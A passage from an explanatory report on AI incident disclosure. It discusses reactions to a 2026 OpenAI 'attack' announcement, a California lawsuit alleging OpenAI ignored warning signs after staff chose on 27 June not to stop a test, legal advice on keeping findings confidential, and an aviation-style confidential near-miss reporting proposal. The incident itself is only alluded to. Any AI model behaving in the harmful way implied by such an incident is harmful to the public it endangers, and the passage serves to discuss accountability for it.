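Saying too little also causes problems. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail, and OpenAI's president avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. Hugging Face's chief executive called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The full technical report came out on 26 August, 36 days after the first announcement.

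Reporting candidly also carries a legal risk. OpenAI disclosed in its report that staff had decided on 27 June not to stop the test, and California is now suing the company, alleging that it missed warning signs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the attorney general called the attack the predictable result of OpenAI's internal culture. Other companies may conclude that vaguer reports are safer. The National Law Review advises companies to consider having lawyers direct their investigations, to keep the findings confidential where the law allows.

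Aviation partly solves this problem by letting American pilots who accidentally break a rule report it confidentially to NASA. If they report within ten days, they can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar scheme could protect AI developers that promptly report a near-miss, such as the one on 27 June, but not a company that let the test continue and said nothing.
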